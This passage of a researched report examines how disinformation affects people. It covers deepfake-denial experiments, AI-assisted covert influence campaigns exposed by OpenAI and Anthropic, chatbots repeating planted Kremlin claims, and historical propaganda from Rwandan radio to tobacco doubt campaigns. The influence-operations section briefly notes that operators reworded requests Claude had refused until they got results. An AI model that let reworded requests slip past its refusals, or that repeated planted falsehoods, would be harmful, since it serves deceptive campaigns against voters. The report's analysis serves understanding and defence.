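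Politicians mostly did not benefit from calling a video a deepfake. Only one of four comparisons showed a gain, of 0.14 SD, when politicians blamed their opponents in the November 2022 experiment. Schiff and colleagues suggest that people find video harder to dismiss than text. They also acknowledge that the wording differed, since calling a video a deepfake accuses someone of making it, a bolder claim than saying that a written story is wrong. One denial may have worked in late 2022 but not in 2021 because more people had heard of deepfakes by then, or because an election had just taken place.

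The gain in support didn't clearly depend on people changing their minds about the facts. Three of the experiments found no significant effect on belief in the scandal. The last one used a more precise question, whether the politician had "really said" the words, and belief fell from 44 per cent to about 35. The drop mostly reflected greater uncertainty, as the share choosing the middle of the scale rose from 31 per cent to 36 or 38, while the share who disbelieved the story rose by only two or three points. A denial may therefore help a politician by making voters less sure, even if they don't accept it.

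Politicians who falsely called a true story misinformation won more support than those who apologized and at least as much as those who simply denied it. If a plain denial does almost as well, much of the gain may come from the old advantage of denying things and have little to do with deepfakes. None of the experiments varied how common fakes were, so they measure what a politician gains by crying "fake" today but can't show how much of that gain the spread of fakes has created. The same researchers found that a fact-check can eliminate the gain.

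### Doubting a genuine video

A smaller and more recent experiment suggests that video has become less of a safeguard. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech. The researchers asked them to imagine finding it on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either an apology from the politician or a statement that the clip was a deepfake.

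Participants who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology. They also rated the video as more likely to be manipulated, by about 0.9 points, but this explained only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings. The most obvious explanation for the rest is the apology, which amounts to admitting to being drunk at work. Without a group that saw no response, Grohmann and colleagues can't separate how much the lie raised the ratings from how much the apology lowered them. This is one reason their result looks so much stronger than the one for video in the American experiments.

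One result doesn't depend on that comparison. People who had read the apology were unsure whether one of the two genuine clips was real, even though its subject had just accepted that it was. Their average rating was 4.1, where 4 means undecided. The researchers had defined deepfakes for participants before asking the question, which may have prompted the doubt, but a liar could easily mislead viewers who are this ready to doubt a real recording.

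Both teams also tested whether a false claim of fakery reduced trust in the media in general, and neither found that it did. In the German experiment, people who thought the genuine video was manipulated tended to trust the media less (a correlation of −0.20), though distrustful people may be quicker to suspect a fake. A single statement by one politician is unlikely to change an attitude formed over many years, and both teams measured trust in the same sitting as the statement, so they could not have detected a slow decline.

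Belief in particular stories appears easier to weaken. Grohmann and colleagues cite work by Luo and colleagues (2022) and Van der Meer and colleagues (2023) showing that people who are aware of the threat of misinformation may find accurate information less credible. If so, someone can still say they trust the media while doubting accurate stories.

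## What investigators found in covert campaigns

Investigators piece together covert campaigns from fake accounts, leaked files and company records, so they usually learn much more about the operators than about the audience. The Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016 is a partial exception, because researchers could match the posts in people's feeds with the same people's opinions and votes.

### Russian posts on Twitter in 2016

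The Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts whose operators posed as Americans. Researchers and US investigators generally agree that the agency wanted to help Donald Trump and deepen political divisions. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 election year and collected the posts that appeared in their feeds.

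About 63 per cent of users had at least one of the Russian campaign's posts in their feeds in the eight months before the election, which suggests a total of about 32 million Americans. Most of them did not follow the Russian accounts, but saw the posts because ordinary accounts they followed had retweeted them.

Few people saw much of it, however. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposures, and 10 per cent accounted for 98 per cent. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. In a typical week, more than half of users saw no Russian posts. Strong Republicans saw about nine times as many as Democrats or independents did, so the agency was mostly reaching people who already favoured Trump.

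Participants gave their views on eight issues, such as a border wall and tariffs on China, in April and again just before the election. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in these views, or changes in how far apart people thought the candidates were. They also found no meaningful relationship between exposure and voting, even when they counted people who had preferred Hillary Clinton but then chose a third party or stayed at home. Using a model, they estimated that the actual exposure changed Trump's vote by −0.18 percentage points compared with no exposure, with a 90 per cent interval from −1.15 to +0.78.

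That interval rules out a large effect but not a small one. Its upper end is almost exactly Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, although Clinton would also have had to win states with wider margins. For all but one of 18 attitude measures, the researchers could exclude relationships larger than 0.2 SD, but 0.2 SD is a respectable effect even for a laboratory experiment.

The study had other limitations. One per cent of the sample is 15 people, so the estimates depend heavily on a small group of users, most of them probably committed Republicans. The same posts might have affected undecided voters differently. The researchers did not assign exposure at random, so they can't be confident that the relationships they estimated are causal. They also studied only Twitter posts, not the hacking of political opponents or posts on Facebook, where up to 126 million users could have seen Russian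 content over two years.

The survey could not measure what Eady and colleagues call second-order effects, which come from the public reaction to a campaign. Americans argued for years about whether Russia had decided the election. Someone who lost faith in the result because of that argument may never have seen a Russian tweet, so comparing people by how many such tweets they saw would not detect this effect.

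### The Breakout Scale

Investigators seldom have surveys like this, so they usually rate how far a campaign spread. Many use the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. "Breakout" means that people outside the operation's own network have started sharing its content. AI companies now apply the scale to campaigns they discover among their own users, as in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The last column shows how the two companies rated some recent campaigns.

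| Category | How far the content spreads | Examples from 2026 reports |
|---|---|---|
| One | Stays on one platform, in the community where it started | "Tech and Tariffs" |
| Two | Reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms but real users don't pick it up | A French agency's fake news sites; a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia |
| Three | Real users pick it up on several platforms | International Burke Institute (lower end) |
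| Four | Mainstream media carry it | Russian-run radio content in the Central African Republic |
| Five | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it | "Dark Clark" |
| Six | Prompts a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None of these |

A campaign moves to Category Four when a newspaper prints its false story, whether or not any reader believes it. The ratings also depend on judgement, and the company that caught the campaign usually assigns them.

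### Comments about data centres and tariffs

The two campaigns that OpenAI described in June 2026 relied on fake social media users. OpenAI called the first "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators probably worked in the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising household electricity bills.

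Much of their material was genuine. They posted comments and images on X with links to real news stories about a power grid operator's auctions for generating capacity, and asked ChatGPT for a comic strip based on a regional newspaper's reporting. They also used ChatGPT to write code for managing accounts and to polish reports on their own work.

The same team tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad, although ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on one of them, Li Ying. The team also invented Chinese immigrants in America, including students, mothers and investors, and drafted messages to a YouTuber to encourage a former Chinese police officer to criticise the United States. If that had worked, a real person would have made the argument to a real audience, and the fake accounts would only have provided encouragement.

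OpenAI found no meaningful spread to a wider audience. The Executive Brief's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts stoked US data-centre backlash over electricity prices* reports that Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, called China's AI work "interesting but not effective". He also doubted that a government serious about the data-centre debate would have used OpenAI's own product.

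OpenAI also has a stake in this debate because it needs data centres, but it was careful to say that the operators were exploiting concerns Americans already had. The US interior secretary, Doug Burgum, had been less careful in May, when he said that opposition to data centres was not "organic" and could in some cases be linked to foreign money. A small foreign campaign against data centres can therefore hurt its own cause by giving officials a reason to dismiss people who really are worried about their bills.

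The operators of "Tech and Tariffs", whose cartoons attacked American trade policy, worked in several languages, including Italian and Japanese. They told ChatGPT to draw Trump and leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping. One of them called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for groups of accounts that flood a platform with criticism. Their vocabulary suggested a connection with China's police, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for. The accounts interacted with others on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked. Most of the posts drew little or no response.

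### A sham institute and invented journalists

The Russian accounts that OpenAI exposed in August promoted the International Burke Institute. Its website gave an address in Israel and claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The site credited one article on migration policy to an Australian professor of food science. Fortune (2026) found that another supposed author did not know the site was using her name, and that some of the listed experts had died before the institute existed.

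The site also published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. Its operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts and replies advertising the site on five platforms, and told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian. They apparently took less care with the articles, one of which referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", from a Slavic word for traffic light, where a German would have written "Ampelkoalition".

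Most of the posts had few views, though the Telegram channels linked to the operation generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI therefore put the operation at the lower end of Category Three. A handful of real people in Israel may also have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. The institute says it is a legitimate think tank.

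OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, describes two campaigns that got further. The Russian operators of "Dark Clark" ran a Social Research Center through an invented woman named Mia Clark. The centre presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and hired people there, who seem to have done their research in good faith without knowing who employed them. Much of what the centre published was their original work, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026).

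The operators mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, but they also tried to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. They used ChatGPT to help make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. At least some of the false claims spread widely enough that fact-checkers and officials responded. OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

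AI played a minor part in this success. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. The evidence links them to Politology, the reported successor to the influence operations of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, founder of the Wagner mercenary group.

The Iranian operators of "Bogus Bylines" invented seven journalists and pitched editors articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Between July 2025 and October 2026, about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes columns by one of the invented journalists, Ervin B. Hoskins, that appeared in Daily Kos, Middle East Monitor and a small Florida newspaper. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles, write the pitches and produce batches of social media comments.

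The comments attracted little attention. The articles had a better chance because the outlets already had readers. One had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, though a follower count is a poor guide to how many people read a particular column. An editor who accepted one of these articles gave the operators an audience and some credibility, which their fake accounts had failed to build.

### What AI changed for the operators

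In January 2023, researchers from Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory predicted that language models would lead more operators to run covert campaigns, make the campaigns larger and cheaper, and make their messages more credible and harder to detect. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed well-documented campaigns for Graphika, a company that analyses social networks. They found that the predictions about speed and scale had come true, but the quality of the content had stayed low.

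Their examples are often comically bad:

- CopyCop, a Russia-linked operation, set up more than 200 websites in 2025, many of them imitating real media and political organisations. Its articles sometimes contained the instructions that its operators had given the AI model.
- Falsos Amigos, a network very likely run from China, used AI to summarise and translate articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN while hiding where they came from. Some of its thumbnail images still showed the CGTN logo.
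- Shadow Play, a network of pro-China YouTube channels with AI voiceovers, accumulated 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Some videos had no comments at all, and other comments probably came from fake accounts.

View counts are a poor guide to an audience, as the last example shows. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy judged CopyCop's reach by publicly visible engagement and concluded that it remained limited. The French agency that monitors foreign digital interference was more worried, and reported that CopyCop had already become very visible. Both assessments may be right, since people can come across a claim in many places without responding to the account that posted it.

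Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compared the same operation before and after it adopted AI. DC Weekly was a website that claimed to be American, used invented journalists and belonged to a network with Russian ties. Until 20 September 2023, its operators copied stories almost word for word from other sites. After that date, they used an OpenAI GPT-3 model to rewrite stories. This became obvious when the model's notes appeared in published articles. Some notes mentioned an instruction to take a cynical tone about the US government.

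Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the site began using AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during its busier earlier period. The researchers left out two quiet months just before the switch, which would have made the increase look larger. A statistical measure of topic diversity rose by about half. The operators had previously relied on a few highly partisan sites whose slant suited them. With AI, they could take a story from a mainstream outlet, or translate one from Russian state media, and add the slant themselves.

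In a survey experiment, the rewritten articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. That fits with Graphika's finding of low quality, because the articles they matched were crude copies. Something else in the operation may also have changed on the same date. Evidence from one website also can't show how others use AI.

The ordinary articles probably served mostly to make the site look like a newspaper. Its operators used it to launder more than a dozen invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption. One was a false claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. Cheap filler makes a site like this easier to replace, and similar sites appeared within months of its exposure.

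In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) wrote that generative AI could raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but that it was still an open question, as of October 2026, whether those campaigns influenced public opinion. The improvement in quality is plausible, since editors accepted the Iranian columns and the Russian accounts could ask AI for English without telltale mistakes.

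Documents leaked from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe a more ambitious use of AI: a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas that are hard to expose. Researchers who studied the documents discussed the system with Lawfare. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that the company seemed to be using AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. An opinion article in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) linked its software to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

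A company's own documents may describe what it hopes to sell. As of November 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence that a campaign of this kind was in use. The fully autonomous AI swarm that Schroeder and colleagues warn about is also still a projection.

The most relevant case in Anthropic's September 2026 report is a platform aimed at Malaysian voters, which Anthropic linked to a technology company in Istanbul. Its operators used Claude to build software that combined census and voter data to target all 222 constituencies by race, religion and attitudes to royalty. The platform also ran about 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site. Its makers advertised it as "military-grade". One request was for a million artificial views for the sitting prime minister. Anthropic found no evidence that the platform reached real communities.

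A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news websites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. It rewrote the same stories with opposite political slants for different audiences. On one day in September 2025, its sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. The agency also ran more than 250 fake accounts to comment on the articles, but drew little response from real people.

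AI has therefore made content much cheaper to produce, but it has not solved the harder problem of getting people to read it. Anthropic found that campaigns reached the most real people when state media distributed the content. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare news that a radio station broadcast every day and that sounded to listeners like local journalism. The operator also used Claude to write employment contracts that required loyalty to the president and to Russia. Anthropic connected this operator to Politology as well.

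Claude refused some requests, including one to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. The operator then attributed the same kind of claim to anonymous sources. In the Malaysian case, the operators also reworded requests that Claude had refused. Refusals may slow a determined operator, but these two cases suggest that the operation usually continues until the company closes the account.

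### Campaigns that reach people through chatbots

Chatbots could solve the operators' problem of reaching an audience, since millions of people already ask them questions. LLM grooming, the tactic of planting claims for AI models to pick up, can work in two ways. A model might learn a false claim during training, months before its release, and repeat it from memory. Or a chatbot that searches the web might find the claim while answering a question. A search result is easier to correct than something a model has learned, but a new falsehood can get into search results within hours.

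The main suspect in efforts to spread falsehoods through chatbots is the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, whose many websites attract few human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time.

Maxim Alyukov and colleagues disputed this interpretation later that year in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. In their own audit of four chatbots, about 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site. They blamed "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so a search mostly finds propaganda.

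The two audits' results differ partly because they used different prompts. NewsGuard selected claims that the network was already promoting, and some of its prompts assumed the claim was true or asked for help spreading it. That is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but it can't show how often ordinary users receive false answers. The right remedy also depends on why the models give false answers. If operators are deliberately corrupting the models, developers should look for the operators' websites, but if the cause is missing information, a true report on the subject may help more.

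For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index deliberately audited data voids by asking Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that appear on Kremlin-aligned sites and that mainstream media have hardly covered, such as Russia's supposed capture of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Both models repeated a contested or false claim in about 70 per cent of 128 answers.

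A chatbot can repeat a claim without misleading readers if it attributes the claim to Russia's defence ministry and adds that nobody has confirmed it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 per cent of the answers that repeated one, or about 20 per cent of all 128 answers. For Mistral, the figures were 48 per cent and about 34 per cent. In eight attempts at the Volnoye question, Mistral gave answers ranging from saying that there was no evidence of a capture to stating it as a fact.

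The researchers then tried to fix the problem by blocking 191 websites from Claude's searches. Across 34 matched questions, the number of answers with those sites in the search results fell from 30 to one. But Claude agreed with the false claim in 13 answers when the sites were blocked, compared with ten when they were not. The sample is too small to show whether blocking changed how often Claude agreed with false claims, and the same claims may reach the model through other sites.

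On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting for the midterm elections began in Texas, an account on X posted a video, probably made with AI, that falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of sexual abuse. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account. Graphika and other researchers attributed the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblower videos. The group had spread a similar lie about Minnesota's governor, Tim Walz, in the previous election.

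The next morning NewsGuard found that Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. AI Overview cited sources that did not mention it. Google and Microsoft had both announced safeguards for the election in September.

The speed points to web search as the cause, since developers don't retrain their models overnight. There was also a typical data void, because reporters had not yet had time to investigate. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the article and used to direct the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, thinks the group may have benefited from the chatbots by accident. She argues that they gave the claim "the authority of an answer rather than a post". It is unclear how many voters asked about Talarico that morning or believed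 what they read. But to a voter who did ask, the chatbot would have seemed to confirm the video independently when it was only repeating the video's claim.

### Campaigns that investigators don't see

This section covers only campaigns that were caught, and careful ones are harder to catch. Suppose 100 operations are under way, 80 of them clumsy and 20 careful, and investigators catch 70 per cent of the clumsy ones but only 10 per cent of the careful ones. They will expose 56 clumsy operations and two careful ones, so anyone judging from their reports would think that about 97 per cent of operations are clumsy, when the true figure is 80 per cent. Bad grammar and AI instructions left in the text by mistake make a campaign easier to find, so published cases probably understate how skilful the best campaigns are.

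An AI company sees only what people do with its own models. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasises Chinese models that operators run on their own computers, which would hide the work from American companies. In the Burke Institute case, the operators produced the website's articles without OpenAI's models, and the company found the articles only by following the social media posts.

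Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its examples are the most notable and novel it has found, rather than typical misuse, so they don't show how common a tactic is. A company may also prefer cases that show its safeguards working. Independent researchers provide some check on this. For example, Anthropic's investigation in the Central African Republic began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks Wagner's activities.

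Reach was low partly because Anthropic closed several of the operations it investigated before they had time to build an audience. But early closure can't explain the low reach of Spamouflage, one of the largest known pro-China operations, which Graphika has tracked since 2019.

Operators have reasons to exaggerate their reach. The people behind "Dark Clark" were reporting to a superior, and the Malaysian platform's dashboards recorded millions of views that Anthropic could not verify. OpenAI and Anthropic judge campaigns by views, followers and republished articles, but even accurate counts of these don't show what anyone believed afterwards. A forged document that convinces one minister could do more harm than a video that hundreds of thousands of people scroll past, yet it would probably receive a lower rating.

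## Natural experiments and history: broadcast propaganda and industry doubt campaigns

Most exposed covert campaigns reached few people, so they are poor evidence of what propaganda can do with a large, regular audience. Broadcasters and established industries have had such audiences, sometimes for decades. Economists and political scientists have estimated the effects of several broadcasters by using accidental differences in who could receive their signals. Historians can study the tobacco industry's campaigns through the companies' own files.

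### How a hill can replace an experimenter

People who already dislike a minority are more likely to tune in to a station that attacks it, so comparing the station's listeners with everyone else confuses the station's influence with the listeners' reasons for tuning in. An experimenter would avoid this problem by assigning stations at random. Researchers can sometimes find a natural experiment, a situation that works nearly as well, such as when a hill blocks the signal to one village but not to the next.

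Suppose 40 per cent of people listen to a station in villages with a clear signal, and 10 per cent in villages behind a hill. The party the station favours wins 33 per cent of the vote in the first group and 30 per cent in the second. The clear signal added 30 listeners and three votes for the party per 100 people, so the station won over about one in ten of those who listened only because they had a clear signal.

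This calculation works only if the hill affects votes through reception alone. Villages behind hills may also be poorer or further from a road. Researchers therefore check whether the two groups voted alike before the station existed, or whether reception of a harmless station is associated with the same difference in votes.

### German radio before and after Hitler took power

*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) uses differences in signal strength to study radio's effect on the Nazi vote before and after Hitler took power. The Weimar Republic's last governments broadcast pro-government political news, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly in places with good reception. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and used radio for his own propaganda. In the election five weeks later, radio helped the Nazis.

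The Nazi Party's national vote share rose from 33 per cent in November 1932 to 44 per cent in March 1933. Radio can explain only part of that increase, because the Nazis were also arresting opponents and breaking up their meetings. Still, radio began to help the Nazis within weeks of their taking control of it, after previously hurting their support.

Once the Nazi dictatorship was in place, radio helped the party recruit members and encouraged ordinary people to denounce Jews to the authorities. Antisemitic broadcasts led to more denunciations in places with a long history of antisemitism, but to fewer in places where it had been weak.

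### Hate radio in Rwanda

Hutu hardliners with friends in the government founded Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which went on air in Rwanda in July 1993. Its music, gossip and phone-in shows soon made it the country's most popular station. Radio was the only source of news for most Rwandans. After the president's assassination in April 1994, RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority. At least 500,000 Tutsis were dead by late July.

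*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimates how much of the violence in Rwanda the radio station RTLM caused, using differences in reception created by the country's hills. Software predicted how much of each village the signal reached, and court records gave the number of people prosecuted for violence there. About 77,000 were prosecuted for organised violence, mostly with local militias, and 432,000 for less organised attacks. Villages where the signal covered about 23 percentage points more of the area (one standard deviation) had 12 to 13 per cent more participants. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, made no difference.

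Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants, or 10 per cent of the total, to RTLM. The estimates imply that the station added about 6,000 people to militia violence in villages that could hear it, and another 16,000 through contact between villages. The spread between villages fits interviews with perpetrators, which suggest that the broadcasts won over a few local leaders who then recruited others face to face.

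RTLM could encourage killing without changing what listeners thought of Tutsis, because it also told them, truthfully, that the new government wanted the killing and would not punish it. That information was useful to someone who already wanted a neighbour's land.

Two critics think radio's role was smaller or less certain. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, Straus compared several guesses at the station's range with the dates on which killing began in about two thirds of Rwanda's communes, and none matched well. Some of the most mountainous areas, where FM reception should have been poor, were among the first to turn violent. The international tribunal that convicted RTLM's founders listed about ten cases in which the station named people or places that killers then attacked, nearly all in or around the capital. Straus notes that even 200 such cases would be a tiny share of the violence,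 and calls the station's effect "marginal but real".

In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning (2018) objects that reception is not the same as listening. A third of Rwandan households owned a radio, but the reception model estimates that only about a fifth of the population had a signal. Rwandans also listened in bars and at neighbours' houses, and farmers may have carried radios to hillside fields where reception was better. One militia member spent his mornings on his shop roof with a radio to his ear, then climbed down to tell people what he had heard. Danning found that radio coverage did not help a statistical model predict which villages were more violent. Given two villages, the model picked the one with more participants 64.4 per cent of the time with radio coverage and 64.5 per cent without it.

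The objection about listening is less damaging than it looks. If people in villages with poor reception listened as much as everyone else, a comparison based on reception should have found little or no difference. Random errors in measuring exposure usually make an effect look smaller. The error would create a false effect only if it were linked to something else that caused violence, such as the terrain itself. The prediction test is also a blunt instrument for an influence that accounts for a tenth of participation. A stronger reason for caution is that another researcher, Hollie Nyseth Brehm, analysed the data by commune, a larger unit, and found no significant link between coverage and killing. (Danning wrote the article while working for the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education, an American free-speech group, which has an interest in the answer.)

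The three accounts differ less than their titles suggest. If RTLM caused 10 per cent of participation, the other 90 per cent would have happened without it, which Straus would probably not dispute. None of the three gives much support to the popular idea that radio drove the nation to murder.

The post-genocide government also used radio. Blouin and Mukand (2019) applied the same method to its broadcasts and found that people who could receive them thought less in ethnic terms, trusted members of the other group more and were more willing to meet them.

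### Russian television in Ukraine

Russian analogue television reached parts of north-eastern Ukraine, where the terrain gave some settlements good reception and neighbouring ones none. *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) compares these settlements in the 2014 presidential and parliamentary elections, held soon after Russia annexed Crimea. It uses precinct results and a survey of what people watched, what they thought and how they voted.

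On average, access to Russian television substantially raised support for pro-Russian parties and candidates. The survey suggests that it changed people's opinions rather than only getting existing supporters to the polls. The effect depended on people's prior views. People who had voted for pro-Russian candidates before became more likely to do so again, while those who disliked Russia either didn't react or moved further away.

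The result of such a broadcast therefore depends on who lives within range. Suppose it wins four extra votes from every 100 sympathisers and loses two from every 100 opponents. In a district where 70 per cent are sympathisers, it gains 2.8 votes per 100 people and loses 0.6, a net gain of 2.2. Where only 30 per cent are sympathisers, it gains 1.2 and loses 1.4, a net loss of just 0.2, though the two camps end up further apart. Peisakhin and Rozenas's average effect comes from a region with a long pro-Russian history, so it would be a mistake to apply it to the rest of Ukraine, let alone to Germany or France.

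### Fox News and the order of channels

American cable companies number their channels differently from town to town, partly because they gave each new channel whatever number was free at the time. Viewers watch channels with low numbers more. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, used this to study Fox News, a channel with a conservative slant. People watched Fox for about 2.5 more minutes a week where its number was one standard deviation lower. Those extra minutes raised the Republican share of the presidential vote among those viewers by 0.3 percentage points. The estimated effect of MSNBC was close to zero, but imprecise.

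Martin and Yurukoglu checked whether cable companies had given Fox better channel numbers in conservative towns, which would produce the same pattern without any persuasion. They looked at satellite subscribers, who live in the same towns but get the same channel numbers nationwide. Fox's local cable number didn't predict how much these subscribers watched Fox or how the area had voted in 1996, before Fox had spread.

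They then built a model of the whole electorate, in which people who watch Fox move to the right, come to like it more, and so watch more of it. According to the model, removing Fox from cable would have cut the Republican vote by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 points in 2004 and 6.34 points in 2008. The estimated effect grew because Fox's audience grew and the channel became more conservative. The 2004 estimate is larger than George W. Bush's winning margin of 2.4 points.

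These totals are much less certain than the 0.3 points. Channel numbers change viewing by a few minutes, and the model has to extrapolate from that to a country with no Fox at all. An earlier study by DellaVigna and Kaplan compared towns with and without Fox in 2000, but nearly 40 per cent of the towns it counted as having no access did have it. With better data, that study's estimate is 0.26 to 0.36 points, close to the model's figure for the same year.

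Whether Fox's slant counts as a campaign depends partly on its owner's motive. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that Fox would have attracted the most viewers if its slant had been much more centrist. They also estimate that cable news as a whole increased political polarisation by about as much as the rise measured in surveys over the decade, although that rise was fairly small in absolute terms.

### What the tobacco companies knew and what they paid for

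Broadcasters mostly tell an audience what to think, but the tobacco companies had the more modest aim of keeping people unsure. Their campaign is the best-documented attack on shared knowledge because lawsuits forced them to release millions of pages of internal papers.

By 1950, researchers in Britain and the United States had published large studies linking cigarettes to lung cancer. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the literature for the company and concluded that it tended to confirm the link. That December, after newspapers reported that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, the heads of the leading tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the top lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote privately that nicotine was addictive. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told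 Congress under oath that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive.

In January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, saying there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promising to pay for research into the question. The body they set up, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, spent hundreds of millions of dollars over four decades. Its first scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a respected geneticist who had run America's main cancer charity.

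Much of the tobacco industry's research money went to sound science on other subjects, such as heredity and viruses. The scientists didn't have to lie, because their work kept other possible causes of cancer in view, and as long as it continued, spokesmen could say that the question was still open. The strategy was described in a 1969 Brown & Williamson memo as "Doubt is our product." Lawyers chose some of the projects to find friendly expert witnesses. A separate organisation, the Tobacco Institute, gave journalists a reply to each new study, and reporters who wanted balance printed it.

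The companies also quoted independent studies that happened to suit them. The propagandist in the network model who passes on only real results uses the same tactic.

In Gallup polls, about four in ten Americans said in 1954 that smoking was a cause of lung cancer, rising to about seven in ten in 1969 and above nine in ten by 1990. Policy moved more slowly. The US Surgeon General declared in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Packets carried a mild warning from 1966, and cigarette advertising on radio and television ended in 1971, but the Food and Drug Administration had no power to regulate cigarettes until 2009. Smokers began suing cigarette companies in 1954, but none collected damages for more than forty years. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public.

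Historians can't say how much of this delay the campaign caused, because they can't observe what would have happened without it. Smokers had their own reasons not to believe the news, and members of Congress from tobacco-growing states had reasons to oppose regulation. Public belief that smoking is harmful also rose throughout the campaign, so the companies at most slowed its rise.

Even a small delay was enough to do great harm. The historian Robert Proctor estimates one lung cancer death for every three or four million cigarettes smoked, and Americans smoked more than 500 billion a year in the mid-1960s. If the campaign kept sales 1 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been, it led to some 1,250 to 1,700 extra deaths a year from lung cancer alone. Opinion polls would not have detected the small change in belief behind a 1 per cent difference in sales.

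### Climate denial

Fossil fuel companies and their allies later did much the same with global warming. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes reported in *Science* in 2023 that between 63 and 83 per cent of the warming projections that Exxon's scientists made from 1977 to 2003 proved accurate, but in public the company stressed how uncertain the science was.

Nobody has a good measure of how the industry's doubt campaign affected public belief. *Below the Surface* (Sobkowicz, 2026) reports that about 48 per cent of Americans attribute warming mostly to human activity, a share that has hardly moved since 2016, although about 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that it is. This gap is consistent with a successful campaign, but equally consistent with people resisting a conclusion that would cost them money or that their political opponents hold, and belief does divide sharply by party. No hills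 kept the message out of part of the country, as they can with a broadcast, so there is no unexposed group for comparison.

General trust in science has survived. Sobkowicz cites a survey of almost 72,000 people in 68 countries that found moderately high trust in scientists. Doubt is concentrated on particular subjects and on who funds the research. In a 2019 survey, 58 per cent of Americans said that industry funding made them trust research less. That is a reasonable reaction to the tobacco industry's conduct, but it also lowers the credibility of honest scientists who receive company funding.

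### China's fabricated posts

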